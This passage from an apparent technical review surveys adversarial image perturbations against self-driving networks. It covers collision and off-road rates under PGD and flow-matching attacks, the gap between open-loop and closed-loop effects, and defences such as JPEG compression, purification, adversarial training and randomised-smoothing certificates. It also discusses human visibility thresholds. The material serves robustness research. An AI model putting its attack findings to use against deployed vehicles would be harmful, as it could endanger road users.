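| 2/255 | 30.4 | 25.3 | 3.2 | 45.6 |
| 4/255 | 44.9 | 39.2 | 10.1 | 65.8 |
| 8/255 | 50.6 | 43.0 | 17.1 | 72.2 |
| 16/255 | 54.4 | 45.6 | 21.5 | 78.5 |
| 32/255 | 54.4 | 46.8 | 23.4 | 78.5 |

In a companion test without an attack, GTRS-Aug collided in 11.4% of scenes and never left the road. A perturbation of two levels therefore added almost half as many collisions as one of 32 levels. The collision rate must rise most steeply somewhere below four levels, but there are no measurements of attacks smaller than two levels.

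The collision rate levels off at 16 levels at least partly because the search for perturbations ran for only 20 steps. With 50 steps, a budget of eight levels produced collisions in 60.8% of scenes, more than 32 levels did with 20 steps. A 32-level budget allows every perturbation that an eight-level budget does, so the highest collision rate it could produce is at least 60.8%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 79 scenes, in which case the rise between eight and 16 levels comes from about three extra collisions.

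Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the strength of the flow-matching attack. A larger budget raised the success rate and made the pictures less similar to the originals. Above the default budget of 0.03, the success rate barely rose, but the pictures kept getting worse. The budget limits changes to the compressed code, not the pixels, so it can't be converted into levels, and their curve can't be plotted on the same axis as DERAIL's.

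### The missing noise baseline

None of these path experiments includes random noise of the same L∞ size as the attack. *Lost in Fog* (2026) reports about 0.05 metres more error in planned paths for every ten levels of noise, while PGD shifted paths by about six metres in the tests on TransFuser and SimLingo. The ratio of these figures would mean little because the planners and the measures of path error differ, and the perturbation sizes can't be matched without a pixel budget for PGD.

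A baseline is important partly because some studies count almost any effect as a success. Bouzidi and colleagues count an attack as successful if the planning score falls at all, and DERAIL succeeded 100% of the time by this standard. They also tested randomly textured patches on other vehicles in the picture. In a test on one drive, the random patch succeeded 100% of the time against GTRS-Aug, although the collision rate didn't change. Over many drives, random patches succeeded 42% to 55% of the time. The collision rates are therefore much better evidence of DERAIL's effect than its success rate.

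### From a wrong output to a wrong movement

In a modular system, a perception error has to pass through the tracker and the planner before it affects the car. Suppose a tracker drops a vehicle only after the detector has missed it in five consecutive frames. If an attack hides the vehicle in 60% of frames, and misses are independent between frames, the chance of missing it in five given frames is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. In a drive of a hundred frames, such a run will probably occur at least once. If the attack works in every frame, the tracker drops the vehicle after five. The average detection rate is therefore not enough to predict the effect on the car, because it doesn't show whether the misses are consecutive.

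The planner adds its own thresholds. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 10 metres per second and brakes when the estimated distance falls to 20 metres. If the estimate is correct, the car must decelerate at 10²/(2 × 20), or 2.5 metres per second squared, to stop in time. If the estimate is eight metres too long, the car starts braking at 12 metres and must decelerate at about 4.2 metres per second squared. The same error would make no difference if the vehicle were 100 metres away, but could cause a crash on an icy road.

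A planner can fail even when perception scores well. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023), Sadeghi and colleagues searched for mistakes in a planner's input that would make it fail while barely lowering the usual perception scores, and found them for two planners in simulated city and highway driving. They altered the output of perception directly, so it remains to be shown that a small image perturbation could produce those mistakes. But the result undermines any argument that a perturbation must be harmless because it barely changes perception scores.

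Once the car moves, an error also affects the camera's later images. If a car with 2.7 metres between its axles travels at 10 metres per second with its front wheels pointing one degree too far to the right, its heading changes by about 3.7 degrees per second. After t seconds, it has drifted sideways by roughly 0.32t² metres. An error that lasts for a tenth of a second moves the car sideways by only 3 millimetres, but leaves it pointing slightly to the right, so without a correction it will be about 13 centimetres off after two more seconds. If the steering error lasts for two seconds, the car drifts by 1.3 metres.

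A working controller notices the drift and steers back. A simple version sets the steering angle to

b − ky − hθ,

where b is the error caused by the attack, y is the sideways offset, θ is the error in heading, and k and h set how strongly the controller reacts. When the car has settled on a straight course, both θ and the steering angle are zero, so y = b/k. With a correction of two degrees per metre, an attack error of one degree leaves the car half a metre off centre. An error of three degrees leaves it 1.5 metres off, which is outside a typical lane. Feedback turns a growing drift into a fixed offset, and whether the offset is dangerous depends on the size of the error.

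This works only if the system can still detect its position. An end-to-end network computes its correction from the perturbed image, so an attack can weaken k as well as add b. A car that has drifted also has an unusual view of the road, and its network may be less reliable on such images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients were larger on new images than on training images, so the same perturbation could do more damage once the car has drifted.

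### Results in closed loop

Zeng and colleagues tested SimLingo in a closed loop on ten routes of Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test, applying each attack once every ten frames. They used PGD, flow matching and the one-step gradient-sign attack, along with three attacks designed to look natural. Of these three, NCF and PerC-AL change the image's colours, and DiffAttack uses an image-generating model.

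The table orders the attacks by how far they shifted SimLingo's path in the open-loop daytime test. The other columns are closed-loop averages over the ten routes. A route counts as blocked if the car stopped for a long time without good reason.

| Attack | Open-loop path shift (m) | Route completed (%) | Blocked (%) | Off-road rate (%) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
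| NCF | 0.98 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| DiffAttack | 1.70 | 5.1 | 70 | 18.6 | 0.6 |
| PerC-AL | 2.21 | 10.6 | 50 | 26.1 | 1.4 |
| One-step gradient sign | 2.64 | 42.3 | 70 | 15.0 | 2.7 |
| Flow matching | 3.36 | 17.3 | 60 | 40.1 | 1.5 |
| PGD | 6.79 | 23.1 | 70 | 16.3 | 2.4 |

The shift in a single path is evidently a poor guide to what happens when the model drives. Leaving aside the one-step attack, the less an attack shifted the path in single frames (open loop), the less of the route the car completed when the model drove (closed loop). NCF had the smallest open-loop effect, but in closed loop the car never got going.

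Zeng and colleagues distinguish attacks that freeze the car from those that drive it into danger. NCF belongs to the first group, since a car that never moves can't leave the road or hit anything. A small shift is enough to freeze a car that is about to set off if it shortens the planned path. The car then stays where it is and receives almost the same image again. Feedback doesn't correct the error, because staying still seems reasonable for a car that is already stationary.

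They consider flow matching the most dangerous attack because it had the highest off-road rate and the car's distance from its route kept growing. However, PGD and the one-step attack caused more collisions, so the ranking depends on the type of failure. Attacks that let the car travel further also give it more chances to collide. Cars under the one-step attack, which caused the most collisions, completed more than twice as much of the route as those under flow matching.

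With ten routes, a difference of ten percentage points in the blocked column is one route. This test also lacked a random-noise baseline, but the clean result of 100% shows that SimLingo could complete these routes with unaltered pictures.

A simulator can also pause while an attack runs, whereas a car on the road keeps moving. Flow matching took about 6.7 seconds to compute each altered picture on a powerful graphics card, and PGD took 1.2 to 1.8 seconds. At 10 metres per second, a car travels 67 metres in 6.7 seconds, so the picture the attacker started from is long out of date by the time the altered one is ready. A perturbation prepared in advance for many frames, as in UniAda, avoids this delay but must work on scenes the attacker hasn't seen.

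In *AD²* (2026), closed-loop driving error did not rise steadily with the perturbation budget. On one route, with every fourth frame attacked, TransFuser's driving score (higher is better) was 1.1 at a budget of four levels and 21.6 at eight, so it seemingly drove better under the larger budget.

A larger budget can't make the worst case milder. But the attack computes its perturbation one frame at a time, and the perturbation that does the most damage to one output may not do the most damage to the whole drive. For example, a larger perturbation might make the car stop early, while a smaller one sends it into the path of another vehicle. Drives at different budgets also diverge after the first different steering command, so later attacks act on different scenes. On a single route, one extra collision can decide the score. It would take several runs at each budget, on many routes, to tell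 whether the dip at four levels is a property of TransFuser or due to chance on that drive.

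## What weakens or limits the effect: image processing, robust training and certificates

Most of the attacks described so far alter the image after the camera has produced it, so the perturbation goes through only the rounding, compression and resizing that software applies afterwards. A pattern on a road sign is also affected by the lens, sensor noise, demosaicing, denoising and tone mapping, and the camera photographs it from a different distance in every frame. A loss of effect measured for one kind of perturbation may therefore not apply to the other.

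### Rounding to whole levels

An ordinary image file stores pixel values as whole numbers. If an attack raises a value of 120 by 0.4, the file still stores 120 and the change disappears. If the attack raises it by 0.6, the file stores 121, a full level above the original.

Rounding pixel values to whole levels can make a perturbation larger but less harmful. Suppose the changes in a perturbation are spread evenly in size from 0 to 0.6 of a level. Rounding erases five in six of them and enlarges the rest to a full level. The root-mean-square change rises from 0.35 to 0.41 levels, but to first order the effect on the output falls by 44%, unless the larger changes are on the more sensitive pixels.

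Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, measured how much the success rates of 20 open-source attack tools for image classifiers fell when pixel values were rounded to whole levels. Six tools were unaffected. For eight, the success rate fell by more than 50 percentage points, in some cases from 100% to 10%. Of the 14 affected tools, only the one-step gradient-sign method could avoid the problem through its settings, presumably because a whole-number budget makes every change a whole number of levels.

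How much rounding weakens an attack depends on the size of the perturbation. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), rounding rarely matters for a gradient-sign attack that changes pixel values by a tenth of their range, or about 25 levels, but it matters for much smaller changes. Rounding stops attacks that don't account for it, but it isn't a dependable defence because an attacker can plan for it. Bu and colleagues built an attack that searches only among images with whole-number pixel values, and it succeeded almost every time.

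Rounding protects even less against a pattern in the scene, because light doesn't come in whole levels. If the unaltered scene would have produced a value of 120.3 and the pattern adds 0.4, the camera records 121 instead of 120. Over many pixels with different fractional parts, adding 0.4 raises about 40% of the recorded values by a full level, so the average change is still about 0.4.

### Noise, colour processing and compression

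The first-order estimate predicts that sensor noise offers little protection. Noise adds its own effect to the output but does not cancel the perturbation's. On a 320×160 picture, the noise's effect is typically about 300 times smaller than the perturbation's for the same change per value.

Yet *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) reports that noise, blur and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of successful iterative attacks on image classifiers, a share it calls the destruction rate. This is probably because an iterative attack fits its perturbation closely to the network's response around one exact picture. Noise moves the picture away from that point, and the gradient there may be different.

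Small perturbations can be made more resistant to image processing. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018), perturbations computed to withstand Gaussian noise also survived rotation, blur and JPEG compression much better than ordinary ones.

Demosaicing affects only changes introduced before it. One simple method fills in a missing green value with the average of its four green neighbours. Changing those neighbours by +2, −2, +2 and −2 levels leaves the average the same, whereas raising all four by two levels raises it by two. Demosaicing therefore weakens fine alternating patterns more than smooth ones. The denoising filters that *Adversarial RAW* (2022) lists among the usual processing steps should also remove fine patterns more readily than coarse ones.

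Tone mapping can shrink or enlarge a perturbation. A common curve raises each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 1/2.2. It turns a rise from 10 to 12 levels into a rise of about five levels, and a rise from 200 to 202 into a rise of about one, so the same pattern could grow in a shadow and shrink on a sunlit wall. Simple brightness and contrast changes offer little protection on their own. In the 2016 tests, they undid less than 5% of one-step and basic iterative attacks, and less than 20% of attacks that aimed for the least likely class.

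How much a camera pipeline weakens a perturbation depends on both the pipeline and the perturbation. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (Phan, Mannan and Heide, 2021) notes that image processing can destroy, introduce or amplify a harmful pattern. It describes changes to raw sensor data designed to fool a classifier when the images come from one image processor but not when they come from others. On automotive processors, these changes fooled the targeted pipeline 92% of the time. A camera that removes one perturbation may therefore still be vulnerable to another designed for it.

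Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021), in *All You Need is RAW*, propose a defence that converts a finished picture back into Bayer data and processes it again with a learned camera pipeline to remove the perturbation. The driving network does not need retraining. But Phan and colleagues could approximate a camera's processing closely enough to attack through it, so an attacker might do the same with this extra stage.

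JPEG compression mostly discards fine detail. It divides the picture into 8×8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of that pattern's step size. In the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, the steps run from 10 for some coarse patterns to 121 for a fine one. A change of two levels at all 64 pixels has a total strength of 16. Suppose all of it goes into one pattern that was absent from the original block. It rounds to zero if that is a fine pattern with a step of 100, but rounds up to 20 if it is a coarse pattern with a step of 10. Higher quality settings use smaller steps and erase less.

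### Resizing

Shrinking a picture reduces random noise because neighbouring errors cancel. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half the colour range to Cityscapes pictures. Their method, explained below, correctly labelled 34% of pixels when it processed the noisy pictures at full size, but 86% when it first halved their width and height.

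An attacker who knows about the resizing can avoid this loss by shifting all four pixels of a block in the same direction. A perturbation computed for the wrong image size may have no effect, as Arnab and colleagues found on everyday photographs.

### The dispute over moving cameras

A camera captures less detail in a distant sign. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres wide covers 75 pixels at 10 metres and 25 pixels at 30 metres. Each pixel in the distant picture has roughly the average colour of a block of nine pixels in the nearer one, so a fine pattern that causes an error at 10 metres can vanish at 30.

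On these grounds, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that such patterns posed little threat to moving vehicles. They altered photographs of stop signs to fool YOLO, a widely used object detector, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. The table gives the percentage of signs YOLO detected.

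| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65 | 28 |
| One-step gradient sign | 57 | 29 |
| Iterative gradient sign | 29 | 27 |
| Slow search of 2013 (L-BFGS) | 34 | 33 |

The iterative attack more than halved the detection rate at half a metre and had almost no effect at a metre and a half. But YOLO already missed 72% of the unaltered signs at the longer distance, so the detection rate had less room to fall. One-step patterns made to fool a separate sign classifier had a larger effect at the longer distance. At half a metre, YOLO detected 47% of the signs with these patterns, compared with 67% of unaltered ones. At a metre and a half, it detected 7%, compared with 30%. Lu and colleagues think these patterns were coarser and so easier to resolve from further away.

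They also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. They suspected that the perturbation had not caused even those two errors, and argued that a majority vote over successive frames would keep the car safe.

These attacks were weak, despite a budget of 51 levels. Lu and colleagues computed each pattern for a single view, and they acknowledge that their attack on YOLO needlessly targeted irrelevant outputs. They left open whether a pattern could work from most distances and angles.

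Chen and colleagues describe Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), a 2018 method that optimises a single pattern on a sign's surface for many distances, angles and lighting conditions. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking objects across frames makes an attack harder, but that carefully made examples still reliably deceive the detector. The 2017 claim therefore holds only for printed patterns computed for one view.

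Neither side of this dispute tested changes of only a few intensity levels on the road, though Lu and colleagues mention that smaller budgets worked even less well in their physical tests. Altering the image after the camera captures it avoids the problem of viewing distance, because the attacker can add the same pixel changes to every frame, as UniAda does.

### Cleaning the picture before the network

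Chen and colleagues also tested ways of cleaning pictures before they reach openpilot's Supercombo network. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer than 8 bits. Randomisation resizes and pads the picture at random, or adds noise. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, reconstructs the picture. The last row of the table shows the effect of retraining the network on a mixture of attacked pictures.

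The figures are average changes, in metres, in the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead. A negative value means the estimated distance is shorter than on the clean image.

| Defence | Noise, 0–20 m | Noise, 60–80 m | Auto-PGD, 0–20 m | Auto-PGD, 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.14 | 34.45 | 8.49 |
| Median blurring | −0.02 | −1.89 | 25.57 | 2.20 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 1.66 | −2.57 | 28.87 | 0.94 |
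| Randomisation | 4.51 | −24.18 | 5.04 | −21.25 |
| Diffusion model | −1.06 | −5.27 | 4.98 | −3.77 |
| Retraining on mixed attacks | 0.25 | −43.04 | 5.84 | 1.47 |

The noise columns give a rough idea of the error that each defence causes by itself, since noise barely shifts the undefended estimate. Randomisation removed nearly all of the attack's effect at close range, but it made a vehicle 60 to 80 metres away seem more than 20 metres closer, with or without an optimised attack. That error could make a car brake for no reason. Bit-depth reduction seems to work well at long range, where a shift of 0.94 metres remained under Auto-PGD. Part of this may be luck, because the defence shortens the estimated distance by about 2.6 metres while the attack lengthens it.

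Blurring was more useful for detecting stop signs, raising average precision from 70% to 95% under noise and from 73% to 85% under the one-step attack. In all these tests, the attacker apparently did not account for the cleaning step, so one who did could probably do more damage.

Cleaning a frame takes about 20 milliseconds with the simple filters but one to two seconds with the diffusion model. At 10 metres per second, the car travels 10 to 20 metres before the diffusion model finishes.

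### Training on perturbed pictures

Robust training, usually called adversarial training, changes the network instead of the picture. It looks for the parameters θ that

minimise the average, over the training pictures, of [ the maximum of J(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ whose size is at most ε ].

For each batch of images, an attack such as PGD approximates the inner maximum. The training step then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. The attack on the next batch uses the updated network. With ten attack steps, this takes about eleven times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training.

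Adversarial training minimises a model's loss under the worst perturbation of size up to ε. To first order, this is equivalent to penalising the size of the loss gradient, so it flattens the start of the curve of error against perturbation size. It should lower the curve everywhere up to ε, because the worst case covers all smaller perturbations too, but it sets no limit on the error beyond ε. When Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier with ε set to 0.3 of the colour range, its accuracy held up to that size and dropped sharply soon after. Testing only at the ε used in training would miss such a drop.

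In street scenes, robust training can make error rise more slowly as perturbations grow without making the network reliable. With perturbations of eight levels, the ten attacks of Halmosi and colleagues reduced the mIoU of even the best of three robustly trained networks to 21.8% on Cityscapes.

In the 2025 tests by Chen and colleagues, retraining on mixed attacks cut the short-range shift under Auto-PGD from 34.45 to 5.84 metres. These figures may overstate how well the defence works. The researchers seem to have trained and tested on fixed collections of attacked images, without updating the inner maximum by attacking each retrained network afresh. Retraining on plain Gaussian noise reduced the Auto-PGD shift to 7.43 metres, while retraining on one-step attacks left it at 16.83. This supports that reading, because noise contains no information about the worst case but could easily teach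 a network to ignore perturbations made for its older version.

The shift of −43 metres under noise is also hard to explain. Chen and colleagues think training improved short-range estimates at the expense of long-range ones, but the same network's average shift at 60 to 80 metres was under 1.5 metres for every optimised attack. A defence against rare attacks is of little use if ordinary noise can make a distant car appear much closer than it is.

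Retraining a stop-sign detector on one kind of attack sometimes made it more vulnerable to another. Training on RP2 patterns lowered average precision under the one-step attack from 73% to 41%. Mixed training raised that figure to 89%, but lowered the score under Auto-PGD from 95% to 88%. Chen and colleagues don't report how the retrained detectors performed on clean images.

Fischer and colleagues measured how training on noise, rather than on optimised attacks, affects accuracy on clean street scenes. They trained HrNetV2, a segmentation network, on pictures with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation was a quarter of the colour range. Its pixel accuracy on Cityscapes fell from 97% to 91% and its mIoU from 81% to 57%. Because mIoU weights every class equally, its larger drop suggests that accuracy fell most for rare classes and small objects. This noise is far stronger than a perturbation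 of two levels, and training against small perturbations might reduce accuracy much less. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy under mild regularisation.

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, tested 32 kinds of visible disturbance, such as blur, noise and fog, on a segmentation network and a network that controls steering and speed. Retraining on common disturbances helped the systems adapt to new environments. This result has little bearing on optimised changes of a few levels, because the researchers set the strongest disturbances just below the point at which they themselves could no longer understand the scene.

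### Randomised smoothing

An attack can show that a defence fails, but not that it works. A certificate proves that the output cannot change when the perturbation is smaller than a given size, called the certified radius. Exact verification methods can prove this for small networks. According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, their running time usually grows with the square of the number of neurons and layers, and even leading verification competitions use segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters.

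Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed for large classifiers in 2019, avoids analysing the network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the picture many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the top class has a probability of at least p under this noise, and every other class has a probability of at most q. The answer then stays the same for every perturbation whose L2 size is below

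R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Since q can't exceed 1 − p, a simpler and slightly more cautious radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, R is 0.32 if p is 0.9 and 0.58 if p is 0.99.

The proof relies on the overlap between the distributions of noisy copies of the original and perturbed images. A perturbation δ shifts every noisy copy by δ, so the two distributions largely coincide when δ is small compared with σ. In the worst case, the boundary of the top class is a flat surface at right angles to δ, and the probability of that class falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). This probability reaches one half, below which another class could become more likely, when ‖δ‖₂ equals σΦ⁻¹(p).

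The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. It also holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%, because the software estimates p from a limited number of samples.

### Certifying a whole street scene

Applying this method separately to every pixel causes two problems. First, the radius for the whole image is the smallest radius of any pixel, so one unstable pixel can ruin the certificate, as *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also explains. Second, each pixel needs its own test, and false certificates add up. If each of the two million pixels in a Cityscapes image has a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, the image could contain about 2,000 false certificates.

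SegCertify, by Fischer and colleagues, labels a pixel only if its top class has a probability above a threshold τ. All labelled pixels then share the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ). A statistical correction keeps the chance of any false certificate in the image below 0.1%.

With that correction, certifying large radii takes many more samples. A class with a probability of only τ would still be predicted in all 300 samples with probability τ³⁰⁰. To certify any of the two million pixels, τ³⁰⁰ must be below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Once τ exceeds about 0.93, no pixel can be certified, even if its label never changes across the samples. In their tests with 300 samples, accuracy collapsed at almost exactly that value of τ.

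The table gives their Cityscapes results, with accuracy, mIoU and unlabelled pixels as percentages. The fourth column converts each radius into levels per colour value, assuming that colour values run from 0 to 1 and that the change is spread evenly over the full 2048×1024 picture.

| Size at which the network processes the picture | σ | Radius R | R in levels | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Unlabelled | Seconds per picture |
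|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, ordinary network | – | – | – | 97 | 81 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Full | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.017 | 88 | 59 | 11 | 93 |
| Full | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.035 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 92 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.035 | 86 | 54 | 10 | 76 |
| Quarter | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.042 | 83 | 42 | 11 | 229 |
| Quarter | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.083 | 77 | 38 | 20 | 230 |

The certified accuracy of 88% holds only within a small radius. For a change spread evenly over the picture, that radius allows less than a fiftieth of a level per value, which rounding would erase when the picture is stored. It also allows a change of about 43 levels to a single colour value, which an attacker would be less likely to choose.

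Changing every value in a Cityscapes image by one level, the smallest whole-number step, gives a perturbation of L2 size 9.8. Even if p were 0.9999, certifying a radius that large would require noise with a standard deviation more than two and a half times the range from black to white. Gaussian smoothing therefore can't certify even this change at this resolution.

Attempts to increase the radius have had limited success. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) adds different amounts of noise to different parts of the image, because each label may depend mainly on its surroundings. On Cityscapes, this method did not outperform a version of SegCertify, even with 153,600 samples per pixel. One suggested reason is that the noise pattern may not match the regions the network uses.

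Median smoothing is the counterpart for detectors and distance estimates, whose outputs are numbers rather than classes. Fischer and colleagues mention that Chiang and colleagues (2020) used it to certify object detectors. The system returns the median of its outputs on noisy copies of the image. A perturbation with an L2 size of σ, for example, can't move that median outside the range between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the outputs on noisy copies of the original image. If those percentiles are 18 and 23 metres, the estimated distance stays between them. Researchers have also begun to test smoothing on forecasts of where road users will move, in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026).

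### Faster certificates and weaker guarantees

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* avoids sampling by building a network with a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much a change in the image can move the scores. If a pixel's two highest scores differ by M, the pixel keeps its label under any perturbation with an L2 norm below M/(√2·L).

All the pixels share one budget, which allows a stronger guarantee for the picture as a whole. The software sorts the correctly labelled pixels by radius and adds up the squares of the radii, starting with the smallest, until the total reaches the square of the budget. An attack can't flip more labels than the number of squares added. If every pixel in a 1024×1024 picture had a radius of 0.001, an attack with a budget of 0.1 could flip at most 10,000 labels, or about 1%.

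On Cityscapes pictures of that size, this network had a certified pixel accuracy of 81.8% at a radius of 0.1 and 77.3% at 0.17, and each certificate took about a tenth of a second. SegCertify reached 83.1% and 84.8% at the same radii but took about a minute per picture. It scored higher at the larger radius than at the smaller one because it used more samples there, since any label certified at 0.17 is also certified at 0.1.

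Lipschitz certificates are more practical for a moving car because they are fast, but the design has drawbacks. It excludes standard transformer networks, whose attention layers have no Lipschitz constant. Certified pixel accuracy can also be high overall while the guarantee for one class is weak. In a medical test, the same method could guarantee only that a perturbation of size 0.1 would hide at most 61% of polyp pixels. The guarantee for pedestrians might be just as weak, since they fill a similarly small part of many images.

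Some recent guarantees cover random perturbations rather than the worst case. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) draw perturbations at random from a chosen distribution, record how far the network's scores move, and calculate a range that will contain the scores for a new random draw with, say, 99% probability. The method works on large segmentation networks, including some for Cityscapes. But in an image with millions of values, the most harmful perturbation can move an output over a thousand times as far as a typical random one of the same size. A guarantee for 99% of random draws can therefore hold even when a worst-case perturbation within the same size limit ruins the segmentation.

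### Between the certificate and the attack

For any one network, the size of the smallest harmful perturbation lies between the certified radius and the size of the smallest successful attack. The attacks of Rony and colleagues made networks mislabel 99% of a full-size Cityscapes picture while changing each pixel value by at most 0.24 levels (median), or an L2 size of at most 2.4. The certified radii in the table run from 0.17 to 0.82, which is 3 to 14 times smaller than 2.4.

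However, these figures aren't lower and upper bounds on the worst case for a single network. Rony and colleagues attacked an ordinary DeepLabV3+, while Fischer and colleagues certified a smoothed network trained on noisy images, which would probably withstand larger attacks. The attack also had to change nearly every label, while the certificate guarantees that no certified label will change. An attack that flipped a single label, or erased one pedestrian, would need only a much smaller perturbation.

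*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* compares both limits on the same network, but with 500 photographs of pets instead of street scenes. At small budgets, the certified accuracy was close to the accuracy under the strongest of three attacks. The gap widened as the budget grew. The certificate becomes too pessimistic because it allows for any combination of score changes within the Lipschitz limit, including combinations that no image could produce. The attacks may also have missed perturbations that do more harm.

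## What people can see: visibility thresholds and image-difference measures

Whether people can see a change of two levels in a colour value depends on how the screen turns colour values into light, how far away they sit, how long they look, and what else is in the picture. Attack papers usually make assumptions about visibility instead of testing it. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, limited their perturbations by a pixel norm such as L∞ or L2. Half of the 27 used the norm because other papers did, and a fifth assumed without evidence that it matches human perception.

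### Measuring a just noticeable difference

Psychologists measure visibility as a just noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change that observers detect at a stated rate under stated viewing conditions. They have to state a rate because nobody goes from never seeing a change to always seeing it at one exact size. The share of trials on which people report a change rises along an S-shaped curve, called the psychometric function:

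P(s) = g + (1 − g)·F(s).

Here s is the size of the change, g is the rate at which people give the same answer when there is nothing to see, and F(s) is the rate of true detection, which rises from 0 to 1. The JND is the size at which P(s), or sometimes F(s), reaches the chosen rate.

The value of g depends on the task. In a forced choice, observers must say which of two pictures was altered. Guessing is right half the time, so g is ½, and experimenters often take 75% correct as the JND because F is then one half. In a same–different test, observers see two pictures and say whether they differ, and g is the rate at which they call identical pictures different. A cautious person who answers "different" only when certain will miss changes that they could have picked out in a forced choice. In a third method, observers increase the change until they can just see it. This gives a size directly,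 but each person decides what counts as seeing it.

### From brightness levels to contrast

The eye responds mainly to contrast, the difference in luminance between neighbouring areas relative to their average. For a pattern that alternates between two luminances, the contrast is

(L_max − L_min) / (L_max + L_min).

On a standard sRGB display, a grey with colour value v (from 0 to 1) has a luminance of ((v + 0.055)/1.055)^2.4 as a fraction of white, except at the darkest levels. Raising half the pixels in a mid-grey area at level 128 by two levels and lowering the other half by two gives luminances of 0.2232 at level 130 and 0.2086 at level 126. The contrast, their difference divided by their sum, is 0.0146/0.4318, or about 3.4%.

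| Change | Dark area (level 40) | Mid-grey (level 128) | Bright area (level 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 level | 4.4% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| ±2 levels | 8.9% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| ±4 levels | 18% | 6.8% | 4.5% |
| ±8 levels | 34% | 13% | 9.0% |

The same budget therefore gives about four times as much contrast in a dark area as in a bright one. Room light reflected from a real screen narrows this gap. If the reflection adds 1% of the luminance of white, the contrast of a two-level change at level 40 drops from 8.9% to 6.0%.

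The table assumes that red, green and blue rise and fall together. Green supplies about 72% of the luminance of a grey, red 21% and blue 7%, so a two-level change to blue alone has a contrast of 0.24% at mid-grey. If an attack chooses independently whether to raise or lower each colour, the typical contrast of a two-level change falls from 3.4% to about 2.5%.

By the usual textbook figure, people in good viewing conditions can detect light and dark bars with a contrast of somewhat less than 1%. This figure is for bars of medium width, with a few cycles (pairs of bars) per degree of visual angle. Finer bars need more contrast, and at 50 to 60 cycles per degree even black and white bars blur into grey.

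The number of cycles per degree depends on the screen and the viewing distance. On a monitor with pixels 0.25 millimetres wide, viewed from 60 centimetres, one degree spans about 42 pixels, so a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel has 21 cycles per degree. From two metres it has 70, which is too fine to see at any contrast. Enlarging the picture lowers the number. If software shows a 320×160 frame at five times its size, every pixel becomes a 5×5 block, and from 60 centimetres the same pattern has about four cycles per degree, close to where the eye is most sensitive. A perturbation that nobody can see in a small printed figure may be obvious on a large screen.

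Attack perturbations often look like noise, which mixes patterns of every width. Suppose the sign of a two-level change varies at random from pixel to pixel on mid-grey. On the monitor above, about a sixteenth of the noise's power lies in patterns of up to five cycles per degree in each direction. The contrast of that part is a quarter of 3.4%, or 0.85%, which is close to the limit of detection. A two-level perturbation is therefore borderline on a plain background, and small differences in the display or in the perturbation's structure can make it visible or invisible.

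Detail in the picture also hides a pattern of similar width, an effect called masking. Suppose a viewer can detect a contrast of 1% in a plain sky but needs 5% among leaves. A two-level change in the sky at level 200 has a contrast of 2.2% and is visible, while the same change in leaves at level 128 has a contrast of 3.4% and is not. In this example, the limit should be about one level in the sky but could be nearly three in the leaves. A single ε for the whole frame is therefore either stricter than necessary in the foliage or too loose in the sky, and many road scenes contain large areas of smooth sky and asphalt.

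A perturbation could be easier to notice in video than in a still picture. An attack that computes a new perturbation for every frame produces flickering noise, while one that repeats the same perturbation, as UniAda does, lays a fixed pattern over a moving scene, like dirt on the lens. The experiments described below all used still pictures, and none used images from a driving camera.

### How large a change people notice

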